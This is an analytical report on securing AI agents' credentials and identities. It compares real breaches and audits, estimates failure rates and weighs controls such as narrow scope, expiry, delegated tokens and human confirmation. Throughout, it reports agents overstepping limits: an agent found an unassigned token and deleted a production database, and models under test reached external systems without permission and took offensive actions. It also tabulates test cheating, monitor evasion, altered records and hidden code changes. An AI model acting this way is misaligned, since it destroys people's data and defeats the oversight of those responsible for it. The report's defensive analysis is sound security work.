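In 2026, several AI models under test reached external computer systems without permission. The published counts of these events differ more than any others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers one security exercise by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and was testing a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, which the company found by searching a huge archive of its transcripts.

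| Source | What was counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the AISI exercise | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 43 runs | 21% |
| Anthropic, on its archive | Incidents of unauthorised access | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | Runs of 25 written scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, by model |
| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating | All passes, with no instruction against it | 37.1% |
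| Zhang, public data | Sessions with severe monitor evasion | 4,990 sessions | 1.9% |
| Zhang, Transluce staff | Sessions with severe monitor evasion | 3,671 sessions | 0.0% |

Adding the first two rows gives 13 events in about 481 million, or one in 37 million. This combined rate describes neither setting, because the archive is so large that the AISI exercise hardly affects the total. A company planning a similar exercise would be badly misled by it, as would a company that used the 21% to predict the behavior of an agent that sorts invoices.

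The archive's denominator is also debatable, because it includes a great many transcripts in which the model could not reach the internet and so could not have failed in this way. A first automated pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which gives a rate of one incident in 2.3 million. Anthropic's earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. That search missed some transcripts with access, including the one behind the fourth incident, which dated from January and was found in August.

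The numerators also differ. Anthropic's statement that it found nothing else in the archive covered only behaviour of similar or worse severity, which would exclude milder behaviour such as borrowing a dashboard's token. AISI's nine runs include any action beyond the intended scope that affected real people or organisations. Security exercises also favour persistent models. Anthropic noted in its August post that these exercises reward creative ways around obstacles, and that agents often look for other routes when they can't complete a task. A test with a broken target may therefore produce far more violations than the same test with a working one.

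### One in 10,000 over a million actions

Suppose that an agent goes beyond its task once in every 10,000 actions, and that a company's agents take a million actions a month. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the volume:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 a month.

Most of the agent's 100 failures a month might be trivial. But if one in 50 did real damage, the company could still expect two damaging failures a month, even though the agent behaved properly 99.99% of the time.

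A small firm whose copy of the same agent takes 1,000 actions a month could easily go half a year without a failure and conclude that the agent was safe. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a month is about 10%. With 10,000 actions a month, the chance is 63%. In practice, failures may come in clusters. If a shared credential expires, hundreds of agents can meet the same error within an hour, and any that respond by looking for another credential will do so at about the same time. Clustering doesn't change the long-run average number of failures, but it means many more of them happen on the worst days.

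The failure rate depends on whether it is measured per action or per session. If a coding session consists of 200 actions, a failure rate of one in 10,000 actions means that about 2% of sessions contain a failure. A vendor and a critic could therefore quote different rates for the same agent and both be truthful.

Rates this low are also hard to measure in advance. A tester would need about 30,000 independent runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 failure at least once. After 500 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million runs. A rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. After Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that could be passed by cheating, the model became willing, in simulations, to take harmful actions to complete a task. It behaved worse than it had before that training, and worse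 than several models Anthropic had released.

A reviewer who samples 10% of the million actions should see about ten of the 100 failures. Reviewing everything requires automation. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take one person more than 17 years to read at one a minute, day and night. Anthropic used Claude for the review, so its count of four also depends on how reliably one model detects another's misconduct.

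## Which failures recur and which are new

The individual cases are better evidence than a failure rate of what turned a bad step into a loss and whether an older kind of program would have taken the same step, since a rate shows neither. Most of what went wrong in these cases could have happened before AI agents existed, and much of it had already happened by then.

### Nine cases compared

The table compares the two federal audits with seven incidents. D (documented) means a published account describes the failure, A (absent) means the known facts rule it out, and U (unknown) means they don't show whether it occurred.

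| Failure | GSA | HUD | Okta | Cloudflare, 2023 | Microsoft | Drift | Vercel | PocketOS | Cline | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No listed owner | A | U | U | U | U | U | U | A | U | 0 of 9 |
| Access not removed | D | D | U | A | D | U | D | U | U | 4 of 9 |
| Excessive scope | U | U | U | D | D | D | D | D | D | 6 of 9 |
| Incomplete rotation | U | U | D | D | U | D | D | A | D | 5 of 9 |
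| Secrets stored in the open | U | U | D | U | D | D | D | D | U | 5 of 9 |
| Custody by a vendor | U | U | D | D | D | D | D | A | A | 5 of 9 |
| Late detection | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | A | U | 7 of 9 |
| Action nobody asked for | U | U | A | A | A | A | A | D | A | 1 of 9 |

Of the 72 cells, 33 are documented, 13 are absent and 26 are unknown. The two audits account for 11 of the unknowns because the inspectors general examined controls rather than reconstructing an intrusion.

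In the table, detection counts as late if the organisation took more than a week to notice the misuse or the leftover access. Vercel has not published when it noticed, but Trend Micro dates the first use of the employee's token to March 2026, and Vercel announced the breach on 19 April. Cline corrected its tampered release within hours, but nobody has published when the thief took the token. Custody by a vendor means that an intruder took credentials from a company that held them for its customers. Microsoft counts because its customers had emailed it passwords.

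Rotation counts as incomplete if an organisation responding to an intrusion left some exposed credentials working. By that standard, Okta made the same kind of mistake as Cloudflare, because Bradbury's timeline shows Okta had to revoke a second batch of session tokens two days after the first. Context.ai's failure to cancel its users' tokens when it closed its product counts as both access not removed and incomplete rotation.

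Calling the scope excessive is partly a judgement in two cases, because Cloudflare has not explained why Smartsheet had administrator rights or published the permissions it gave Drift.

The most surprising row is the one for missing owners, which has no documented case even though a missing owner is one of the standard warnings about non-human identities. SC Media's *The inheritance problem* (2026), a notice for a webcast sponsored by the identity company Radiant Logic, describes an employee who builds an agent and then leaves, after which the agent and its accounts keep all their privileges but have no owner. Missing owners may have contributed to several of the cases. Cloudflare could hardly have believed that four working credentials were unused if each had had an attentive owner. But Prince and colleagues do not mention owners, and neither do most accounts of breaches, which follow the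 intruder's route. In the two cases where the facts are known, somebody was responsible. Crane had made the PocketOS token himself, and GSA had assigned custodians to its retired bots. Assigning custodians was not enough, though, because nearly all of them kept their access too long.

PocketOS is the only case with a documented action that nobody asked for. In the breaches from Okta to Vercel, intruders chose the steps, and at Cline an outsider did, whether or not they worked through the agent. The two audits get a U because neither agency was reading its bots' logs, so odd behavior could have gone unnoticed. PocketOS also shows two of the older failures: the token allowed too much, and it was in a file the agent could read. If either failure had been absent, the agent would probably have received an error message instead of deleting the volume.

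The seven incidents are in the table because something went wrong and somebody published a detailed account of it, so these counts don't measure how often each failure happens. A company that stops an intruder within an hour may never publish anything, so seven late detections out of nine do not mean that 78% of misuse goes unnoticed for a week. Six cases of excessive scope also don't show how much broad scope adds to the danger. If ten companies lost data and all ten had issued tokens that were too broad, but every company that lost nothing had issued equally broad tokens, scope would not explain which ones were hit. Measuring the effect of scope would require records from companies that had no incident, which nobody has collected here.

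The cases are not independent either. The second Cloudflare intrusion used credentials exposed through the Okta breach, so two of the table's columns describe one chain of events. A theft from a vendor also appears in the table only once, no matter how many customers it affects. Vega's *Vercel April 2026 Security Incident* (2026) describes the compromise of Context.ai's application as part of a campaign that may have affected hundreds.

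### The script as an unrecorded limit

The bottom row has one documented case, but the reason it is there applies to any agent with a broad credential, as the following invented example illustrates.

Suppose the wholesaler also runs a stock bot. The bot's token for the stock system permits 200 operations, but its script calls only two, to list the day's deliveries and update the quantities every night. The other 198 include changing prices, deleting products, exporting customers' addresses and creating users. Because the script never calls them, they matter only if somebody steals the token or changes the script. The script can still do harm with the two it uses, for example by setting every quantity to zero after reading a faulty delivery file.

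Now the firm gives the same token to an AI agent and asks it to keep the stock records accurate. The agent can use any of the 200 operations. If it finds two entries for the same kettle, it may delete the one that next month's orders refer to. Nobody has stolen the token or edited any code, and a permissions review would show no change to the account. But the firm has lost the limit the script imposed by using only two operations. Nobody had recorded the script as a control, because its author was only trying to get the stock updated.

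GSA relied on this kind of limit when it responded to the warning about mass deletions. According to GSA OIG, it said that a bot could not delete data unless somebody had programmed it to. Yet GSA's original bot policy did not treat the script as a control. None of the twelve security controls that the policy told system staff to update covered which operations the script called. An office that replaced a bot with an agent and kept the account could have left most of a well-maintained security plan unchanged.

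Surapani and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. Earlier software agents worked with "predefined action spaces", whereas a language-model agent chooses its tools from their descriptions and revises its plan as results come back.

Combinations of operations add to the problem. With 200 operations, there are 40,000 ordered pairs, counting repeats. A reviewer who spent a minute on each operation would finish in under three and a half hours, but spending a minute on each pair would take about four weeks of nonstop work. Most pairs are harmless, but exporting customers' addresses and then sending a file to a supplier may not be.

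A good model will ignore most of the 200 operations most of the time, but the agent still adds a new risk to the existing risk of token theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the token. If the agent takes 100,000 steps a year, and each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly using one of the 198 operations, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 9.5% a year. A thief would probably do more damage than a mistaken agent, but in this example the mistake is nearly ten times as likely as the theft.

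The script was never a strong control. A thief with the token can bypass the script, and any developer can add a third operation in an afternoon. A firm can limit an agent in a similar way by having the software around the model offer it only two operations. The PocketOS agent had no such limit, because it could run commands in a terminal. It also used a token that nobody had assigned to it, so counting the operations that an agent's own token allows can understate what the agent can do. If the stock agent can read a file containing a second token that allows 150 other operations, it can perform up to 350 operations.

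### Other claimed differences

Writers on the subject also claim that agents differ from older software in how they interpret tasks, gather access, create other agents and leave records. The cases support some of these claims better than others.

In the PocketOS case, an agent interpreted its task in a way its owner did not intend. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from "an interpretation of a task, and that interpretation can drift". Fixed programs depend on interpretation too, but a developer decides once what "copy the invoices" means, while an agent decides again in every run.

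Abdelwahab also argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The PocketOS incident does not support this, because nobody has reported further damage after the deletion. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity incidents gives mixed support, since in some of them the models tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Misreading the situation therefore does not fully explain the model's actions.

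Test results also suggest that the PocketOS deletion was not a fluke for that model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of an Anthropic safety report, reports a destructive-action rate of 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one set of coding tests, compared with 18–25% for Claude Mythos Preview. The testers had written the start of the model's output, so these rates do not estimate how often destructive actions occur in ordinary use.

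Agents have also gathered access beyond what anyone gave them. The PocketOS agent took a token from a file, and Anthropic found Claude working around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Older programs can collect credentials too, as the malicious version of Trivy did, but its developers had written that step into the code, whereas nobody had programmed the PocketOS agent to take the token.

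None of the nine cases shows an agent expanding its own permissions, which is different from finding an existing key. Midnight Blizzard used Microsoft's test application to give other applications a mailbox role, but the people in that group made the decision, not the software.

The claim about agents creating other agents rests mostly on argument. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe agents that start sub-agents and pass them instructions and credentials, often without a clear record of who is accountable. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that each hand-over should narrow the permitted actions. They find that OAuth handles a single hand-over well but cannot handle a chain of them. If the stock agent starts a sub-agent to check one delivery and has only its own token to pass on, the sub-agent gets access to all 200 operations when it needs only one.

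The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found sub-agents' permissions being raised in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). That could mean nearly 100 cases per million completions, but the rate is hard to interpret because most of the completions may have involved no sub-agent. Each cybersecurity incident that Anthropic reviewed involved a single copy of Claude, and none of those copies tried to coordinate with other agents. Cline's tampered release did put a second agent on users' machines, but whoever published the release chose to do that.

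Accounts that create other accounts are also an old problem, as Cloudflare's invented employee and the extra OAuth applications that Microsoft described show. Giving an agent the power to create accounts would make that power easier to use by mistake.

The last claim concerns logs, which show what an account did and whether it had permission, but not why it acted. In the PocketOS case, the purpose of the deletion is known only from Crane's post, which relies on the explanation the agent gave afterward.

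Okta's logs did not record a purpose either, so that failure is old. But when a fixed program acts, an investigator can usually read its code to find out what a command was for. The new problem is that an agent has no code that explains its commands in this way. The nearest substitute is the record of its instructions and working, which the system that received the request does not normally hold. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines investigators left with chat traces, fragments of prompts and tool logs, none of which explains the events by itself. His case is invented, but Crane's published evidence is not much better.

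### Three views of what an agent is

The wholesaler has to register its new agent. Its form for service accounts has fields for an owner, a purpose and an end date, while its staff form has fields for a manager, a role and the sums the person may approve alone. People who write about agents disagree about which form fits, and some think the firm needs a new one.

Kurtz and Krawiecka define non-human identities to include AI agents, along with service accounts, API tokens and devices. Hale (2026), in *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, argues that security staff only need to reframe what they already know. Au (2026), in *The Agent Smith Dilemma*, calls every agent "a new proxy identity", which adds the useful point that an agent acts for somebody. Surapani and colleagues partly agree, writing that none of the security principles they apply to agents is new.

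The table is the best argument for this view. Seven of its eight rows describe failures that any program's account can have, and those rows contain 32 of the 33 documented cells. A firm that already lists its accounts, limits their permissions and closes them on time can extend the same work to agents. If it builds a separate system for them, it may end up with two incomplete lists, and its staff may focus on the newer one while old service accounts keep accumulating.

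The 200-operation example is the main reply. A service-account form records the account's purpose, which is a fair guide to what a script will do but a much weaker guide to what an agent will do. A reviewer who reads "updates stock quantities" and approves the broad token has checked the agent's purpose but not what the agent could do with the token.

Otsuka and colleagues hold that agents need their own kind of identity system, one that "must be designed from first principles". Their reasons are that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that proves which agent is acting cannot guarantee what it will do; that many copies of a model can run at once; and that an agent may keep no memory between sessions. They therefore define an agent's identity as a continuing relationship between what someone has declared it to be and what observers see it do.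 SC Media, in a webcast notice, also counts agents as a separate type of identity, beside people and other non-human identities, because agents inherit permissions from both.

Bradshaw reaches a similar conclusion from a hypothetical procurement agent whose builders, in a hurry, reuse a service account with broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix" that the finance system approved automatically. Bradshaw wants each agent to have a named sponsor, a bounded mandate, narrow permissions, a declared level of autonomy and a record that would survive an investigation.

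Much of this list is familiar. GSA's 2021 playbook already called for a sponsor, and narrow permissions are ordinary least privilege. The mandate and the level of autonomy are newer, because they are meant to specify in writing some of what a script used to determine. They are probably the best argument for a separate category, or at least for extra questions on the existing form.

Otsuka and colleagues give reasons that are weaker than their conclusion. A credential never guaranteed what an account would do, as Okta found when an intruder used a valid password. A model that always gave the same output for the same input could still take an unexpected step when given a bug report that nobody had foreseen, so random variation isn't the main difficulty. Running many copies at once isn't new either, since ordinary web services do it. Though they write that identity systems built for people "have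 collapsed" under the weight of agents, their own assessment is milder. They rate one standard, which gives each running program a short-lived certificate, as ready for production, and they find the large gaps in delegation and governance. They also list agents as one of four types of non-human identity, so part of the disagreement is about the label.

Another group of writers compares agents with staff who may err or disobey. Rod Trent argues in myITforum's *The Identity Crisis No One Is Ready For* (2026) that companies must treat deployments of the most advanced AI as insider risks. He cites the research firm Gartner's finding that machine identities are increasing at 94% of organisations, but this doesn't show that agents behave like insiders. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), which Cisco sponsored, Matt Caulfield of Cisco compares agents with new employees.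 He says employers spend weeks or months interviewing applicants and checking their backgrounds, but "we hire agents in minutes". Kurtz and Krawiecka, who are in the first group, also belong in this one because they want controls on agents to be at least as demanding as those on staff with privileged access.

This comparison starts from the right assumption, that someone with valid access may misuse it. Passwords, IP address restrictions and two-factor login mainly keep outsiders out, and at PocketOS there was no outsider. Firms have long dealt with the same problem among their staff. They do not let a clerk who adds a supplier also approve its first payment, and they can make that rule without deciding whether the clerk is dishonest or careless.

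The evidence that agents err is better than the evidence that they disobey. Anthropic has published case studies of "agentic misalignment", in which a model acts on a motivation of its own against the user's instructions. In one, the model aimed to protect another model, and in others, agents altered records or hid a code change. Anthropic presents these as examples for testers to build on, so they do not show how often agents behave this way at work. In the real cybersecurity incidents Anthropic reviewed, Claude seems to have been overzealous rather than disobedient, since it never left its assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done. However, the company has reported rare concealment by earlier versions of another model.

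An agent differs from an employee in ways that matter for control. It has no legal standing, cannot lose its job and may not remember yesterday's correction. Caulfield's remark that no vetting exists for agents is also too strong, because developers and outside testers examine models before and after release, though not for the particular job a firm has in mind. One set of tests can cover every copy of a model, whereas people have to be interviewed individually, but every copy also shares any weakness the tests miss. If the wholesaler misjudges the model behind 300 agents, all 300 have the same weakness, whereas a mistake in hiring one clerk is limited to that clerk.

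For the wholesaler, the service-account form is the better place to start. The nine cases strongly support listing the agent with its other programs, and they offer no good reason to keep a separate inventory. But the wholesaler should not rely on the form's "purpose" line when it sets permissions. It would do better to ask what a careless or disloyal holder could do with the access, as it does for a clerk. Firms have seldom asked this about scripts because they could read the code.

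## Which controls would have prevented these failures

The wholesaler can find the danger by asking what a careless or disloyal holder could do with an agent's access, but it still has to choose its controls. The table tests eight common controls against the seven incidents. It leaves out the two audits, which reported no misuse, and it assumes that each control was in place and working. The placements are judgements, because several of the companies have not published all the facts.

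| Control | Would probably have prevented the loss | Might have prevented or reduced it | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory with a named owner | Cloudflare, Microsoft, Cline | Vercel | Okta, Drift, PocketOS |
| Automatic expiry | Microsoft | Okta, Cloudflare, Vercel, PocketOS, Cline | Drift |
| Narrow scope | Microsoft, Vercel, PocketOS, Cline | Okta, Cloudflare, Drift | None |
| Tokens that last an hour | Cloudflare, Cline | Okta, PocketOS | Microsoft, Drift, Vercel |
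| Permission check on each agent action | Cline | PocketOS | Okta, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Drift, Vercel |
| Human confirmation of irreversible steps | PocketOS | Microsoft, Cline | Okta, Cloudflare, Drift, Vercel |
| Separate backups | PocketOS | None | The other six |
| Monitoring by someone who can read the logs | None | Okta, Cloudflare, Microsoft, Drift, Vercel, Cline | PocketOS |

### Listing credentials and ending them

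A useful inventory lists, for each credential, who is responsible for it, what it can do, when a program last used it and when it should expire. Cloudflare's staff needed the last-used date in October 2023, when they left four working credentials in place because they believed nobody used them. Cline's staff relied on a management page that omitted the exposed token. An inventory would have helped little at Okta, where the problem was a password saved in the wrong place.

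Recording a credential's owner is of limited help, because the owner may not know what the credential permits. Crane owned the PocketOS token but thought it was a token for web domains, and would have listed it as one. The inventory should therefore take each credential's permissions from the system that issued it.

For an agent, the firm also needs to list what the agent does. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first task in complying with European law is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The same list helps security reviewers if its entries are specific enough to test, such as "drafts invoices, cannot pay them" rather than "accounting agent".

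Automatic expiry ends access on a set date unless somebody renews it. GSA's custodians kept their access for months because somebody had to remember to remove it. An expiry date would have ended that access without anyone having to act.

The length of the period matters. Cloudflare's intruder arrived on 18 October and used two of the leftover credentials together on 15 November, 28 days later. The intruder probably needed both. If they had expired every 90 days, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one expired in those 28 days would have been:

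1 − (62/90)² ≈ 53%.

With a 30-day period, the chance would have been 99.6%. But a shorter period means more renewals, and more programs that stop when somebody misses one. A firm can reduce that risk by warning the owner, then disabling the credential for a while before deleting it, so that staff can quickly restore a forgotten year-end job.

Permissions have to expire as well as secrets, so the approval of Microsoft's test application in the corporate tenant needed its own end date. Expiry gives little protection when a product is in daily use. Drift's customers, for example, would have kept renewing its access until the thefts.

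### Limiting what a token can do and how long it lasts

A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, while narrow scope limits what the thief can do with it. The intruder at Cloudflare used credentials that were at least four weeks old, and hour-long tokens would have expired long before then. But a prepared attacker may need less than an hour. At BeyondTrust, an intruder was using a stolen session token within 30 minutes of its upload.

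If Crane had created a one-hour token the day before the PocketOS deletion, it would have expired and the agent would have received an error. But the deletion took only nine seconds, so an agent could have completed it at almost any point while the token was live. A token that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion regardless of its age.

A short token lifetime also gives little protection if the means of renewing the token is stored beside it. In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the vendor KloudStax, calls a refresh token kept in the agent's environment "a long-lived secret by another name". This is probably why hour-long access tokens would not have protected the customers of Drift or Context.ai, since both vendors had to store whatever their products needed to keep working.

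An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a copied token less useful. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps one private. The login service ties the token to the matching public key, and the application signs each request with the private key. A thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. DPoP therefore protects against misuse of a token leaked in a log, but not against an intruder who copies both the token and the private key, or an agent that misuses its own token.

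Another precaution is to keep the credential away from the agent entirely. A proxy, a separate program between the agent and the outside service, can add the credential to each request as it leaves. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in such a proxy, the agent could not have found it in a file. Thakker warns that a proxy which adds credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If every agent shares one credential behind the proxy, the outside service's logs also won't show which agent made a request.

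Narrow scope is the only control in the table that might have helped in all seven cases. Hindsight makes it look better than it is, because anyone can name the permission that mattered after a loss, but a developer has to choose permissions in advance, and only from those the system offers. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that concern about coarse scopes led to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests. An ordinary scope might allow "payments", but this extension lets an application request permission to pay $1,240 to one named supplier. It could also describe a token that only manages web domains, but the hosting company would have to support it.

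Limiting an agent's own credential is not enough if the agent can find another. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find orphaned credentials, which no longer have an owner, and use them to gain more access. The PocketOS agent ran into a credential problem, then found and used a token that still had an owner. Tighter permissions produce more refusals, and each refusal may lead an agent to look for a way around it. A firm that narrows an agent's permissions should therefore also remove readable secrets from its surroundings. Running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with only what the task needs, does this more reliably than searching for every stray key.

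### A token that names both the user and the agent

HUD had to choose between a login that identified the employee and one that identified the bot. A delegated token identifies both. OAuth's token-exchange standard, published in 2020, includes a field called "act", for actor, that identifies the program acting for the user.

Suppose a clerk at the wholesaler asks the invoice agent to enter the morning's invoices. She has signed in, and the firm's login service issues the agent a token with these contents:

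| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | The clerk |
| Actor | The invoice agent |
| System | The accounting system |
| Permission | Create draft invoices of up to $5,000 |
| Expiry | In 15 minutes |

The agent reads an invoice for $1,240 and proposes to create a draft. Before the request reaches the accounting system, separate software verifies that the token is genuine, unexpired and intended for that system. It then compares the request with what the clerk may do, what the agent may do and what this task requires. An operation goes through only if it is on all three lists:

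allowed = clerk's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions.

Creating a draft is on all three, so the software passes the request on and records both names.

The next invoice includes a note that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent tries to update the supplier's bank details. The clerk is allowed to do this but the agent is not, so the software blocks the change and records the attempt. If the agent had been using the clerk's login, the accounting system would have accepted the change. The block applies whether the note is honest, fraudulent or a prompt injection, so the software does not need to tell them apart.

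Thakker recommends this arrangement when an agent does a task for one person. An agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, should act under its own name, with write access only to the tickets' labels and routing. For an agent that changes a company's servers, he would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it, so that an engineer still reviews the change as usual.

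Surapani and colleagues say such a check should combine a record of who delegated authority to whom with a record of where the information behind a request came from. The second record would trace the bank change to the supplier's document, not to the clerk. They want people to be able to trace each action to whoever delegated it, limit it to what was delegated, and contest it afterwards. They write that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

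Sub-agents make the tracing harder. A token can record earlier agents by nesting one "act" field inside another, but under the token-exchange standard those earlier names are informational only, and the receiving system must base its decision on the user and the latest agent. If the invoice agent hands work to a second agent, the accounting system may receive all the names but be unable to verify that each hand-over narrowed the permissions.

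The check also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. The PocketOS agent sent its delete command from a terminal, so software that checked only the agent's approved tools would have missed it. To stop the command, PocketOS would have had to block the agent's direct connection to Railway, or Railway would have had to refuse deletions from tokens with such broad access.

### What a permission check cannot judge

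Suppose the wholesaler ordered 40 kettles and the supplier's invoice is for 50. The clerk asks the agent to sort out the mismatch, and the agent changes the order to 50. The two documents now match, and the agent was allowed to edit orders, but the clerk wanted somebody to ask the supplier about the extra ten kettles. Checking the change against a list of permissions would not catch this mistake, because the list does not include the clerk's reason for the request.

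A more detailed rule could catch this case, for example by forbidding changes to an order once its invoice has arrived. Staff would probably write that rule after the first mistake. Other mistakes would still get through, and a full set of such rules would nearly recreate the fixed script that the agent replaced.

A check on individual actions can also miss their combined effect. Suppose the agent receives an invoice for $20,000, finds that it can't create a draft above $5,000 and enters four drafts of $5,000 instead. Each draft passes the check, but the total is four times the limit. The agent may do this only to get past an error, without intending fraud.

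A daily limit for each supplier would stop this, because the software can add up the drafts. Limits on information are harder to set. An agent might read a customer list, then a table of discounts, and later send a supplier a summary that reveals both. The firm would have to anticipate that combination, and the software would have to track the information even after the agent rewrites it.

### Confirmation, backups and logs

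Human confirmation means that a person must approve an irreversible step before it happens. A message from Railway to Crane's phone, naming the production volume, would probably have saved the database. At Microsoft, requiring a second administrator's approval might have stopped an application from receiving the full mailbox role. But most of the other losses were data thefts. These are also irreversible, but they consist largely of reading and copying, and a company could not ask staff to confirm every read or copy.

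The usual objection to approval requests is that people click through them, as users of Anthropic's coding agent tend to do. NIST compares this with attacks in which an intruder sends login prompts to someone's phone until they accept one. An agent that asks too often can train its user to press "allow" without reading. An agent could also misuse the request channel to ask for a password.

These are good reasons to ask less often. If a session has 200 actions and only two are irreversible, asking only about those two cuts the requests by 99%. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions in advance. These suit routine work better than repairs, where the agent may not know its next step until it sees the result of the last one. It is often simpler to make an irreversible action reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to notice a deletion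 without having to approve it first.

Separate backups would have helped only PocketOS. They can't make stolen information secret again. A backup needs to be recent and inaccessible with the agent's credentials, and somebody has to have practised restoring it. With a nightly backup, PocketOS could have lost no more than a day of bookings, instead of working for a weekend from three-month-old records.

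Monitoring can rarely prevent the first harmful action. No reviewer could have stopped the PocketOS deletion, although one might have noticed the intruders at Microsoft and Salesloft weeks earlier. Reviewers need access to the logs, which GSA's custodians lacked, and must know what each action looks like in them, which Okta's investigators did not. They must also be able to close an account without waiting for its owner. Delegated tokens would make reviewing easier because the agent's name would appear in the log, so reviewers could look for behaviour that is unusual for that agent, even if it would be normal for the employee.

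### Standards in late 2026

NIST has not yet published a complete official guide to agent identity. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstrations using commercial products, published a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). The proposed demonstration would lead to a practical guide for agents inside businesses, with methods and lessons from the centre's labs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. That listing still described the project as "planned".

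The status on NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's current term for AI.) The centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, but had not yet drafted a project description. It was still deciding whether a demonstration was the best approach.

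NIST's August post describes shared credentials, broad access and too many approval requests as problems that identity systems have had for decades. In October it published the second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Its most finished work covers tokens in general. NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on 15 September. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, including those for API access. Such advice could have helped Drift's customers, but a well-protected token can still grant too much access.

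The OAuth extensions DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests became published standards in 2023, so a firm can use them wherever its suppliers support them. Transaction Tokens, a newer extension at an earlier stage, are meant to carry details of the original request through a chain of people, agents and services, so that permissions can narrow at each hand-over. NIST also points to AuthZEN, a common way for applications to check with separate policy software whether to allow a request. AuthZEN would let the wholesaler's accounting and stock systems use the same policy software, but somebody at the wholesaler would still have to write the rules.

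OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has one list for non-human identities and another for agents. The *Non-Human Identities Top 10* (2025) begins with improper offboarding, the failure GSA's auditors found. It also includes excessive privilege, long-lived secrets and people using accounts meant for programs, which probably happened at Okta. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* adds risks such as an outsider redirecting an agent's goal and an agent misusing its tools. Both lists are good for checking whether a plan has missed something. In April, Otsuka and colleagues rated the agent list and NIST's concept paper "directional", meaning sound in concept but without guidance on implementation. The agent list suggests ways to reduce each risk, but they think it doesn't prescribe authorization controls that a developer could implement directly.

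### Agents on employees' credentials

Current practice is far from the delegated token in the invoice example. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) describes a November report by Nudge Security, a vendor that tracks which AI tools its customers' staff use. The figures come from data collected in customers' systems, although Help Net Security tagged the article as a survey, so they don't depend on managers knowing which agents they have. But Nudge's customers may not be typical, and its software can count only the agents it detects.

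Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. The agents ran on 15 platforms, and more than half of these organisations used at least two. Some agents had their own accounts, but often an agent used the OAuth grant or API key of the employee who built it, or a shared team connection. An agent that a sales manager builds in a customer database can reach whatever the manager can. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the manager's, and the agent may keep the same access after the manager changes jobs.

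A typical firm in Nudge's data has seven agents. One person could find an owner for each in an afternoon, so the size of the task is a poor excuse for having no inventory. Finding the agents is harder, because employees build them inside project trackers and sales tools, where security staff may not think to look. Security staff can start with the OAuth grants, which the platforms record. Nudge found at least one connection to an Anthropic product in 74% of organisations and to an OpenAI product in 67%, though a connection doesn't always mean an agent is running.

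### What the controls cost

Narrow permissions slow work down, which is why the wholesaler's developer gave the invoice bot the supervisor role. One solution for an agent is to start by allowing a few operations and use the refused requests to decide what to add. Each refusal takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, which is much less harmful than losing a database but adds up to hours if it happens fifty times a day.

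Software suppliers can reduce this burden with much less effort than their customers can. If the accounting system had come with a role for creating drafts, the developer could have chosen it the same day. Railway could likewise have offered every customer a token limited to domains. NIST writes that for consumers the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", and this seems just as true for a developer with a deadline.

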